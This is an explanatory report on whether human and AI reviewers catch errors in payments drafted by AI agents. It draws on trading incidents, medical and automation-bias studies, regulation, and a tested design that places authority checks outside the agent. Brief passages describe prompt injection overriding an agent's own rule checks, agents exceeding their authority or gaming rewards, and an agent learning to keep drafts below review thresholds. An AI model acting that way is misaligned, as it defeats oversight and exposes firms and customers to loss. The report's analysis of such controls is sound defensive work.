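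None of these studies gave the second model evidence that the first one lacked, which is what Citibank's team needed most. A model given the Flexcube manual and the three field settings would have had a good chance of spotting the two that were missing, but a model given only the e-mails could not have known. Ordinary software could have caught the wrong amount without a model, by comparing the total leaving the bank with the total on the interest notices and stopping the payment if they differed.

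A firm that still wants a second model can measure what it adds by collecting drafts that the first model got wrong and counting how many the second model passes. These drafts should include some in which the first model followed an ambiguous instruction or a misleading field name. The second model's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this count, because a model that is right 92% of the time may still pass most of the errors.

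## How well people catch rare errors: trials, warnings and AI drafts

On 2 May 2022, less than two years after the Revlon payment, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The software displayed 711 warnings, and the trader overrode all the ones that could be overridden. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

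By then, Britain had replaced the FSA with two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Each published a *Final Notice* in May 2024, and together they fined Citigroup's London subsidiary £61.6 million.

### 711 warnings and one click

The trader was hedging a client's trade with a basket of shares that tracked an index. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of the index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

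The trader checked the total in only one of the fields that should have shown it. That field multiplied the number of units by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for the sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

The 711 warnings then appeared in a single list, with 18 lines visible. Most were one of two warnings, repeated for hundreds of individual stocks, that the order was above $50 million or was too large compared with normal daily trading. The warning about the basket as a whole showed no amount, because the data feed was down. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. They removed $248 billion from the basket. The trader dismissed the others all at once, without having to scroll through them.

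A final box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK even though the amount was more than 3,000 times too large. This suggests that adding an amount to the warning in the Revlon case, which looked like the simplest remedy, might not have been enough. People may not read a figure that they believe they have already checked. It would be safer for the software to compare the total with a separately entered figure and refuse to continue if they differ.

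Monitoring during the sale did not work either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on the 284 alerts it received about orders above $25 million. As European share prices fell, that desk telephoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader had noticed the mistake from a separate risk system, which showed a large bet on falling prices instead of the expected bet on rising ones.

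A hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk did not get one until 11 days after the error. Such a limit does not depend on anyone's attention, so it works equally well on rare and frequent errors.

However, limits need maintenance. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, staff raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error. The PRA also found that the firm's equity derivatives traders had changed another limit 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

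### When the second nurse already knows the answer

The software showed its warnings to the person who had made the mistake. A second person might have done better, and hospitals have tested this more thoroughly than banks have.

Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses at one such hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer compared each dose with the patient's chart without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

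Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses had to verify the drug, the amount and any calculation without telling each other what to expect. They usually did tell each other, which the researchers called a primed check.

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

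Doses that received a full double-check had 72 errors per 100 doses, compared with 71 for the others. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The comparison group had only 231 doses, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

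Under a detailed written policy with a flow chart, only 1% of checks were independent, and those 36 checks were too few to show whether independence helps. A payments screen that displays the agent's draft first will prime every checker, regardless of the firm's policy.

For the other 1,577 doses, the second check was optional. Nurses asked for one 416 times, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nurses may have recognised which doses needed a second look, or those who asked may have been more careful anyway.

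A smaller simulation randomly assigned pairs of nurses to double-check or single-check medicines and planted errors among them. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. Double-checking seems to have helped a lot, but two-thirds of the pairs who did it still missed the errors.

The wider evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed that good studies are lacking but defended the selective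 use of independent checks. The review is weak evidence against that position, because only three of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent.

### Two people watching an automatic aid

Experiments with automatic aids come closer to the task of reviewing an AI agent's work. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes students who flew a simulated aircraft on a computer while watching gauges and a map. Some had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

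In one experiment with 80 students, an automated aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A firm's total errors could likewise fall after it introduces an AI agent, even though it has weaker protection when the agent fails.

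The students' distrust of the aid did not protect them. On average they believed it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Reminding payments staff that AI makes mistakes may therefore change their opinions of the agent more than their behaviour.

Another experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft while the other helped watch the screen and did multiplication problems. The second person made no significant difference. Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions.

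Skitka also tested reminders and training. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Students whose training explained how people over-rely on such aids followed 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. But this training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

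Students taking part for course credit have less at stake than payments checkers, and 96 crews are too few to rule out a small benefit from a second person. In a related simulation, two-pilot crews also over-relied on automation, but no pilots flew alone for comparison. The student experiment still resembles many approval processes because the second person looked at the same screen as the first and had other work to finish.

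A well-trained reviewer may catch more of the agent's wrong drafts, but will not see an invoice for which the agent drafted nothing. To find those invoices, someone has to compare the invoices received with the drafts.

### Why people miss rare errors

The students had several chances to catch the aid's mistakes within about an hour of flying. A payments checker may see a serious error only a few times a year, and people miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

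Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. In one experiment with artificial luggage, reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss it, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Targets are even rarer in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the rates well below 1% in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare.

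The rarity of each type of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a payments checker who corrects a wrong amount every day could still miss a changed bank account if that error turns up only twice a year.

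When targets are rare, people answer faster, look at fewer objects and report fewer targets, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. This suggests they have partly changed how suspicious something must look before they report it.

A simple model shows why a checker might do the same. Suppose payments vary in how suspicious they look, following a bell curve, and that payments with errors look on average 2.5 standard deviations more suspicious than correct ones. The checker holds every payment above a certain level of suspicion. In a batch of 10,000 payments with five errors, two possible thresholds give these results:

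| Threshold for holding a payment | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Correct payments held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 4.5 | about 1,110 |
| High | 60% | 3 | about 120 |

The checker is equally good at telling right from wrong in both rows. Raising the threshold lets through 1.5 more errors but avoids nearly 1,000 unnecessary queries. This is worthwhile unless a missed error costs more than about 660 queries, or $6,600 at $10 a query, so the high threshold could be sensible for small bills but reckless for large transfers. The control staff at UBS who had come to expect harmless breaks had in effect raised their threshold, and they kept it high when the amounts reached $1 billion.

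Some misses are due to haste. In one experiment, people who could correct their previous answer caught their own mistakes. A bank could give checkers a similar chance to correct mistakes by holding approved payments for a few minutes before releasing them.

### A better maker and a worse checker

If AI agents make fewer errors than clerks, their checkers will meet errors less often and probably miss a larger share of them. Whether the firm ends up safer depends on both changes and on the number of payments. In this example, all the figures are illustrative:

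| Maker and checker | Payments | Maker's errors | Share missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maker, attentive checker | 10,000 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Better maker, less attentive checker | 10,000 | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Better maker, less attentive checker | 100,000 | 50 | 40% | 20 |

A 40% miss rate is plausible. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Looking for objects in pictures differs from comparing documents, so the finding cannot predict how a payments team will perform.

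At the same volume, the better maker leaves fewer errors. Even if the checker approved everything unread, five errors would remain, as many as with the ordinary maker and the attentive checker. The checker's complacency alone is therefore not a good reason to keep the worse maker.

Whether 20 errors in 100,000 payments is an improvement depends on why there are more payments. If the business has grown tenfold, the original pair would have left 50 errors, so the firm is better off. If the extra volume exists only because agents make it easy to split payments or post more entries, the fair comparison is with the original five errors, and the firm now has four times as many.

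A checker who reviews 200 payments a day would find an error roughly every working day with the ordinary maker, but only about every 17 working days with the better one. On most days with the better maker, the checker would see no evidence that checking was worth the effort.

The example also assumes that the remaining errors are of the same kind. An agent that never mistypes a number may eliminate the easy errors and leave plausible ones that are harder for a checker to catch. An agent can also repeat a mistake, for example by misreading every invoice from one supplier. And fraudsters will keep sending forged invoices however accurate the maker is.

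### What approval rates can show

A firm cannot tell how well its checkers are working from how often they approve drafts. If 50 of 10,000 drafted payments are wrong, a perfect checker approves 99.5% of the drafts, and if only five are wrong, 99.95%. A checker who approves everything unread has almost the same approval rate, 100%. A checker who sends back bad drafts and approves the corrected versions may also reach 100%, depending on how the firm counts.

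Approval rates are more informative when the true number of errors is known, but they can still mislead. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read the full article accepted about as many answers as were right. However, they had accepted some wrong answers and rejected a similar number of right ones.

Gong and colleagues found that software reviewers still reject many AI drafts. This gives the reviewers regular practice, but payments checkers will probably get less because most supplier payments are routine.

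A change in how people approve is a better warning sign, though it can be ambiguous. Silent approvals rose at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which could mean that reviewers were reading less carefully or that the additional changes needed fewer comments.

*Looks Fine to Me* showed that reviewers' confidence does not prove that they caught the errors. A payments system could record whether the checker opened the invoice and how long the review took. These records would reveal some approvals that could not have been careful, such as a two-second review of a 40-page contract. But a checker can open the right document and still miss the error, so a firm also needs to test its checkers on known errors.

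### Planting test errors

Airport screening systems can insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reports them. A payments team could run a similar test by having someone outside the team alter a few of the agent's drafts, for instance by changing a digit in the account number. The list of altered drafts would have to be hidden from both the agent and the checkers, and the payment system would need to block every altered draft, even after approval.

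Planting errors would work well as a way to measure how often checkers miss them. If checkers miss 18 of 100 planted errors, their true miss rate for errors like those is probably between 12% and 27%. A maker who commits five errors in 10,000 payments would need 200,000 payments to produce 100 real errors, and the firm might never learn about the ones its checkers missed.

Planting errors makes errors more common. Adding 95 to a batch of 10,000 payments with five real errors brings the share with an error to about 1%. It is less clear that planted errors make people better at checking. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

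The evidence on other remedies is also discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven of them, including slowing people down and having two people search together. People caught more rare targets only when the researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people whether each answer was right, but this also led to more false alarms.

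A payments team could copy this by starting each shift with a short set of test drafts, many of them wrong, and showing the answers immediately. The firm would then have to decide whether the extra errors caught justified the extra queries, which depends on the size of the payments, as in the threshold example.

The planted errors should cover every kind of mistake that could cause a serious loss. The airport game suggests that practice at catching wrong amounts will not do much to help people catch changed bank accounts. Some tests should also involve misunderstandings like the one behind the Revlon payment.

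### Entering the details twice

In blind re-entry, the checker types the important details from the source document before seeing the maker's draft. Software then compares the two versions and stops the payment if they differ. In the earlier pump supplier example, the checker would enter $10,000 and the bank account number.

This should suffer less from the rarity of errors because the checker does the same work whether or not the draft is wrong. The checker has no ready-made answer to accept, and the software compares the checker's entry with the draft. If the system hides the draft until the checker has saved an entry, it would also prevent the kind of priming seen in the Sydney hospital, where the policy relied on nurses not to tell each other the answer.

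The case for blind re-entry rests more on this reasoning than on direct evidence, since none of these trials tested it on payments. Blind re-entry cannot expose a forged invoice if both people work from it, and it fails if the checker copies the draft from another window or asks an AI tool to fill in the form.

What the checker enters matters too. Re-entering the settings for the Revlon payment would probably have reproduced the mistake, but entering the expected total would have exposed it. At Citigroup in 2022, a colleague who independently entered $58 million as the value of the sale would have given the software a figure to compare with $444 billion.

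The main objection to re-entering payments is the time it takes. At 30 seconds each, re-entering 10,000 payments takes about 83 hours. Re-entering only the 300 with the largest amounts or new bank accounts takes two and a half hours.

### Choosing which payments to check

A firm that cannot check every payment carefully has to choose which ones to check, and a purely random sample is a poor way to find rare errors. If five payments in 10,000 are wrong, a random sample of 500 has only about a 23% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance, the firm would need to check about 4,500.

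Risk-based sampling concentrates on payments that are more likely to be wrong or would cost more if they were, so its success depends on how well the payments are ranked. If the riskiest 500 payments contain four of the five errors, and a checker with more time for each one misses only 10%, the checker catches 3.6 errors on average and leaves 1.4. A less attentive checker who reads all 10,000 leaves two. If the ranking puts only three of the errors in the riskiest 500, sampling leaves 2.3, which is worse than reading everything.

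Ordinary software can rank payments by size, by whether the bank account is new, and by how unusual the amount is for that supplier, without relying on the agent's own confidence. The Sydney hospital results mildly support also letting checkers choose some of the payments they check, because the optional double-checks were the ones associated with fewer errors.

An earlier case at Citigroup shows what can happen when alerts are not ranked by importance. In May 2018 a client asked the bank's London subsidiary to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. According to the PRA, the desk responsible worked through its alerts in sequence, with nothing to show which were most important. It resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert about the sale until the closing auction had ended, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

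The remaining payments still need a random sample, because a ranking can miss a type of error that nobody expected. The sample can reveal a widespread problem but cannot prove that errors are rare. If a firm checks 300 payments and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which would still allow almost 100 errors in 10,000 payments. To show that the rate is below one in 2,000, the firm would have to check about 6,000 payments and find no errors.

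Random selection also makes checks harder to evade. If the firm always checks payments above $25,000 and never checks smaller ones, a dishonest manager can keep every payment at $24,000. An AI agent that learns which drafts come back with queries might do the same without any intention to steal. The firm should give every payment some chance of a full check and hide the selection from both the maker and the agent.

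## What regulators and auditors require of a human sign-off

The FSA fined UBS in 2012 for breaching general duties to act with skill and care and to keep adequate controls. It did not need a rule about how staff should clear breaks. Banks have the same kind of duties when an AI agent drafts their transactions. Regulators' publications specifically about agents are mostly advice, and the EU's AI Act does not appear to cover ordinary payment drafting.

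### A binding rule for brokers

FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, requires under Rule 3110 that a registered principal review a firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. A registered principal is a supervisor who has passed a qualification exam. The rule also bars supervisors from supervising their own activities or having their pay set by someone they supervise, although very small firms can claim an exception. A rule like this would have barred Leeson's double role at Barings. It would have helped less at UBS, where junior staff hoped for jobs on the trading side but did not formally depend on the traders for their pay.

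The rule predates AI agents, but FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, according to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, that their many steps may be hard to trace, and that they may learn to harm investors if their reward is badly designed.

The report's advice on these risks is much looser than Rule 3110. Firms "may wish to consider" where to involve a human, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. The report creates no new rules, although FINRA's examiners will look at how firms manage AI in practice (GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI*). FINRA has since invited firms to describe their approach to agents (InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*), which suggests it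 has not settled on what to require.

### American banking guidance leaves agents out

In April 2026 the three main US banking regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes ordinary rule-based software, so it covers neither an agent that drafts payments nor a simple program that blocks payments above a limit.

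The exclusion is unfortunate, because parts of the guidance would suit a payments checker well. It recommends "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes. UBS's junior controller lacked that standing. The guidance also tells banks to consider the effects of several models relying on the same data or assumptions. This shared reliance can cause a second AI reviewer to repeat the first one's mistake.

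SR 26-2 is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. But regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that agents remain subject to general risk management expectations, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### The Financial Stability Board and dual authorisation

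In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed a "menu" of 12 practices for financial firms using AI (FSB, 2026). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not intend to set an international standard or prescribe one approach.

The draft was stricter about agents that move money, especially customers' money. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* lists restricted access to payment systems, a record of every transaction an agent makes, and approval requirements above a threshold. Design Pty, which responded to the consultation, quotes the last of these as "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value".

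Read literally, the word "or" would make one person's approval enough, and each firm would choose its own threshold. To catch split payments, the threshold should apply to each payment and to the total sent to a recipient over a week or a month.

Design Pty objects that the draft did not explain how a firm should create an approval, record it and later verify it. This matters because nobody could later tell whether a person or an agent had decided to approve many of Bashi AI's changes. Certavixx Technologies, a technology vendor, warns in its *Response to Consultation* that a firm could use the menu of practices to offset weakness in some with strength in others. It wants the menu to include a few faults that nothing can offset, such as unrestricted access to customers' funds or an emergency stop that nobody has tested.

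The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, and for more intensive oversight of riskier uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance is not law, so a firm could face consequences for ignoring it only if national regulators adopt it or refer to it in their own supervision.

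The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk in November 2025. The proposal covered AI agents and asked financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI. They would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they relied on it, then match their controls, including human oversight, to that rating. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how MAS assesses an institution's risk. The proposal dealt with AI governance in general, so a bank would still have to design its own payment approvals.

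### Does the EU AI Act cover payment drafting?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying on the systems too much, override their output and stop them. A separate article requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

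These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to the end of 2027, as Certavixx notes. They will be binding only for high-risk systems. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not drafting supplier payments or journal entries. An agent that decides whether a person qualifies for a loan and then drafts the payment would probably fall under Article 14 because of the credit decision.

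Article 14's two-person rule applies only to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With limited exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement for separate verification is a useful model for finance, because many payment procedures require two approvals but not two checks.

### What an auditor looks for

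The most demanding standard for a review comes from financial auditing and is older than any of this guidance. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the standards for these audits. In 2013, its staff warned auditors that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective.

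An auditor has to check whether the review was precise enough to catch an error that mattered. Suppose an AI agent drafts the month-end entries, and a manager compares the totals with the budget and investigates any difference above $5 million. If a $2 million error could mislead investors, the review is too coarse, even if the manager performs it perfectly every month. Comparing only totals could also miss large errors that cancel each other out.

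The auditor must also test the information the manager used. If the agent produced the report that the manager compared with the budget, someone must establish that the report is complete and accurate. This requirement addresses the problem at Allfirst, where staff valued Rusnak's positions using exchange rates from his own computer.

A firm can prepare for these tests by keeping evidence of what its reviewers did. For a journal entry drafted by an agent, the evidence could include the figure the reviewer expected, the outside record they consulted, any question they asked and how they resolved it. The auditor can then repeat the review on a sample of entries. If the auditor finds no problems in 25 reviews, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

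Section 404 also concerns only errors large enough to matter in the accounts, so a $10,000 theft from a large company may be too small to count. A foolish payment that the company records correctly is not an accounting error, so Section 404 does not cover it either.

SOC 2, the audit Bashi AI was preparing for, is voluntary, though customers often insist on it. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The published criteria include segregation of duties. However, the company describes its own controls, and the auditor tests whether they meet the criteria.

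The wording of a control affects what evidence the auditor needs. If a company writes that "a second employee reviews every change", the auditor needs evidence that an employee did so. An approval from a second account is weak evidence if an agent can use that account. If the company describes only "an approval by a second account", the control may pass the test but provide much less protection. A client reading the report should check the wording of the control as well as the result.

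### An AI agent as the second person

No regulator appears to have endorsed the claim that a firm separates duties by having one AI agent draft a payment and another approve it. The FSB's draft came closest to treating agents as staff. It suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). But that suggestion was about managing agents, and the draft still called for human approval of high-risk actions.

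JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* opposed calling an AI agent an employee. The bank wanted firms to be able to tell an agent's actions from a person's, and to know who had configured, invoked or supervised the agent. The FSB dropped the suggestion from its final guidance, where it wrote that agents "do not reason like humans".

FINRA's rule more clearly excludes an AI agent as the approver of the transactions it covers, because a registered principal must approve them and an agent can't become one. Auditing standards also assume that a person performs a manual review, and they call for auditors to check whether that person has the competence and authority to do it well. An agent's review would more naturally count as an automated control. Auditors often need to test an automated control only a few times, because ordinary software treats the same input the same way every time. A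 language model may treat the same input differently, so a control that relies on one needs more testing.

The safest approach is to treat an AI agent as software acting for whoever instructs it. An agent that drafts a payment and a person who approves it can then form a maker-checker control, provided that person is independent of whoever instructs the agent. The control fails if a manager approves payments drafted by an agent the manager instructs, or if that agent approves payments the manager drafts.

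### Which failures the rules address

| Rule or text | Status | Failures it addresses | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on US brokerage firms | One person in both roles; some causes of deference | Shared errors; inattentive reviews |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | Binding on companies listed in the US | Maker-supplied evidence; careless or imprecise reviews | Losses too small to affect the accounts |
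| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from the end of 2027 for high-risk uses | Over-reliance on AI; reviewers with no power to refuse | Ordinary payment drafting |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance | Agents exceeding their authority; untraceable actions | Firms decide where a human is needed |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance | Deference and shared errors in statistical models | Generative and agentic AI |
| FSB's 2026 practices | Guidance | Unclear identity; some circumvention | Whether the approver checked anything |
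| MAS's 2025 proposal | Proposed guidelines | Weak oversight of risky AI uses | Design of individual payment approvals |
| SOC 2 | Voluntary audit | Shared access and skipped approvals | Depends on how the company describes its controls |

Collusion is the risk these texts cover least. Dual authorisation would not have helped at Punjab National Bank if both officials were involved, as the CBI alleges. Daily reconciliation by staff outside the branch would have addressed that risk better than the controls in most of these texts.

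Inattention is also hard to regulate. Article 14 calls for awareness of over-reliance, but people in the automation experiments followed wrong instructions even after warnings. JPMorgan Chase suggests reviewing patterns of approvals, changes and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping. This is worth doing, although reviewers can learn little from approval rates alone.

TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the FSB's draft defined agentic AI as systems that independently plan and carry out complex goals. Certavixx warns that firms could avoid the stricter guidance by calling such a system a "copilot" or "workflow tool". It suggests basing the controls on what a system has authority to do. By that standard, any system that can send $10,000 to a supplier needs the same limits, whatever its maker calls it.

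### Approving every payment or limiting what can go wrong

One view is that a person should approve every consequential transaction an agent drafts. A person can notice something the rules don't cover, such as a supplier whose warehouse closed last year, and ask about it before the money is sent. Requiring approval for every such transaction also removes the temptation to split payments to stay below a threshold.

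The opposing view is that fixed limits and selective review protect better when transaction volume is high. JPMorgan Chase argues that human review has practical limits and that effective oversight doesn't always require a person to intervene in real time. It wants firms to define which actions an agent may never take, which need human approval or dual authorisation, and which need other controls. The bank has an interest in flexible rules, but FINRA Rule 3110 similarly lets a firm use a reasonably designed risk-based system instead of examining every transaction in detail.

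The strongest argument for selective review is that it gives reviewers more time for risky payments. Spending one minute on each of 10,000 payments takes as long as spending 33 minutes on each of the 300 riskiest, which is enough to call a supplier and read the contract. The argument is weak for a firm with 20 payments a day, where a person might as well check them all.

Fixed limits also cap losses. If agents can send no more than $100,000 a day without human approval, the firm can lose no more than that in a day through unreviewed payments, provided the limit works. A human checker doesn't cap losses, as Citigroup's $444 billion order showed. But a person who knows the supplier might stop a forged $9,000 invoice that passes every limit.

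### Authority checks outside the AI

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a detailed version of the fixed-limits approach. Its principle is that deciding to make a payment should never give an AI the power to make it.

To pay the pump supplier, the agent would submit a structured request with the amount, the recipient and the payment channel. The request would also identify the agent, the person responsible for it and the mandate it was acting under. A separate program with fixed rules would check the mandate, the limits, the current policy and any required human approval. The agent could attach its reasoning, but this would not affect the decision.

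The program either refuses, giving a reason code, or issues a token that authorises one payment. The payment system accepts the token only if it is genuine, matches the request exactly, has not expired and has not been used before. Changing the recipient after approval would stop the payment, as in the guarded commits that Bindschaedler and colleagues proposed. Unlike in their proposal, routine, low-risk payments could go through without human approval. Large, new or unclear ones would go to an approver independent of whoever owns the mandate.

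Gong, Samawi and Medda tested the design on 48 artificial cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Eight were valid requests, and 36 were attacks, such as exceeding a limit, using an expired mandate or reusing an old token. In the other four, the payment was valid but the supplier never delivered the service. They compared the design with an agent that had direct access to payments and with one whose own software checked the rules before each payment.

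| Setup | Attacks accepted, of 36 | Valid requests accepted, of 8 | Undelivered services marked complete, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| Checks in the agent's software | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Separate authority checks | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The second setup blocked payments that exceeded a limit, involved a forbidden asset, relied on an expired mandate or lacked an approval. It failed when someone changed the recipient or payment channel after the check, reused an authorisation, relied on an outdated policy or used prompt injection to override the rules. These failures are a good reason to put the final check in the payment system, where the agent cannot bypass it.

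The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Gong, Samawi and Medda created the design, the alternatives and the tests, and they acknowledge that perfect scores are expected when a mechanism is either compulsory or missing. They used no live AI model and did not test against stolen keys, collusion or an attack on the checking program. Eight valid requests are also too few to measure false alarms well, since a system that wrongly blocked a quarter of valid payments would still accept all eight about one time in ten.

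The design guards against shared identities and bypassed checks better than most approval procedures, because each agent has its own registered identity and every payment must pass the same checks. It can also require the maker and checker to use different keys. It cannot establish whether an invoice is genuine or whether an approver understood it. If a thief has already changed the account number in the supplier file, the program may follow its rules correctly and still authorise the payment to the altered account.

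A firm should apply hard limits to every payment, including those a person approves, and reserve careful human review for the riskiest payments and a random sample of the rest. This protects a busy payments team better than a quick look at every payment, although no one has yet compared the two approaches in a working finance department.

The firm must also control who can change the limits. Gong, Samawi and Medda warn that the key for updating the checking program may carry more power than an ordinary manager's approval rights. At least two people should have to approve a change, and neither should instruct the agent or benefit from the payments. The firm needs the same protection for the manual process it uses when the program is down, because otherwise a dishonest manager can wait for an outage.
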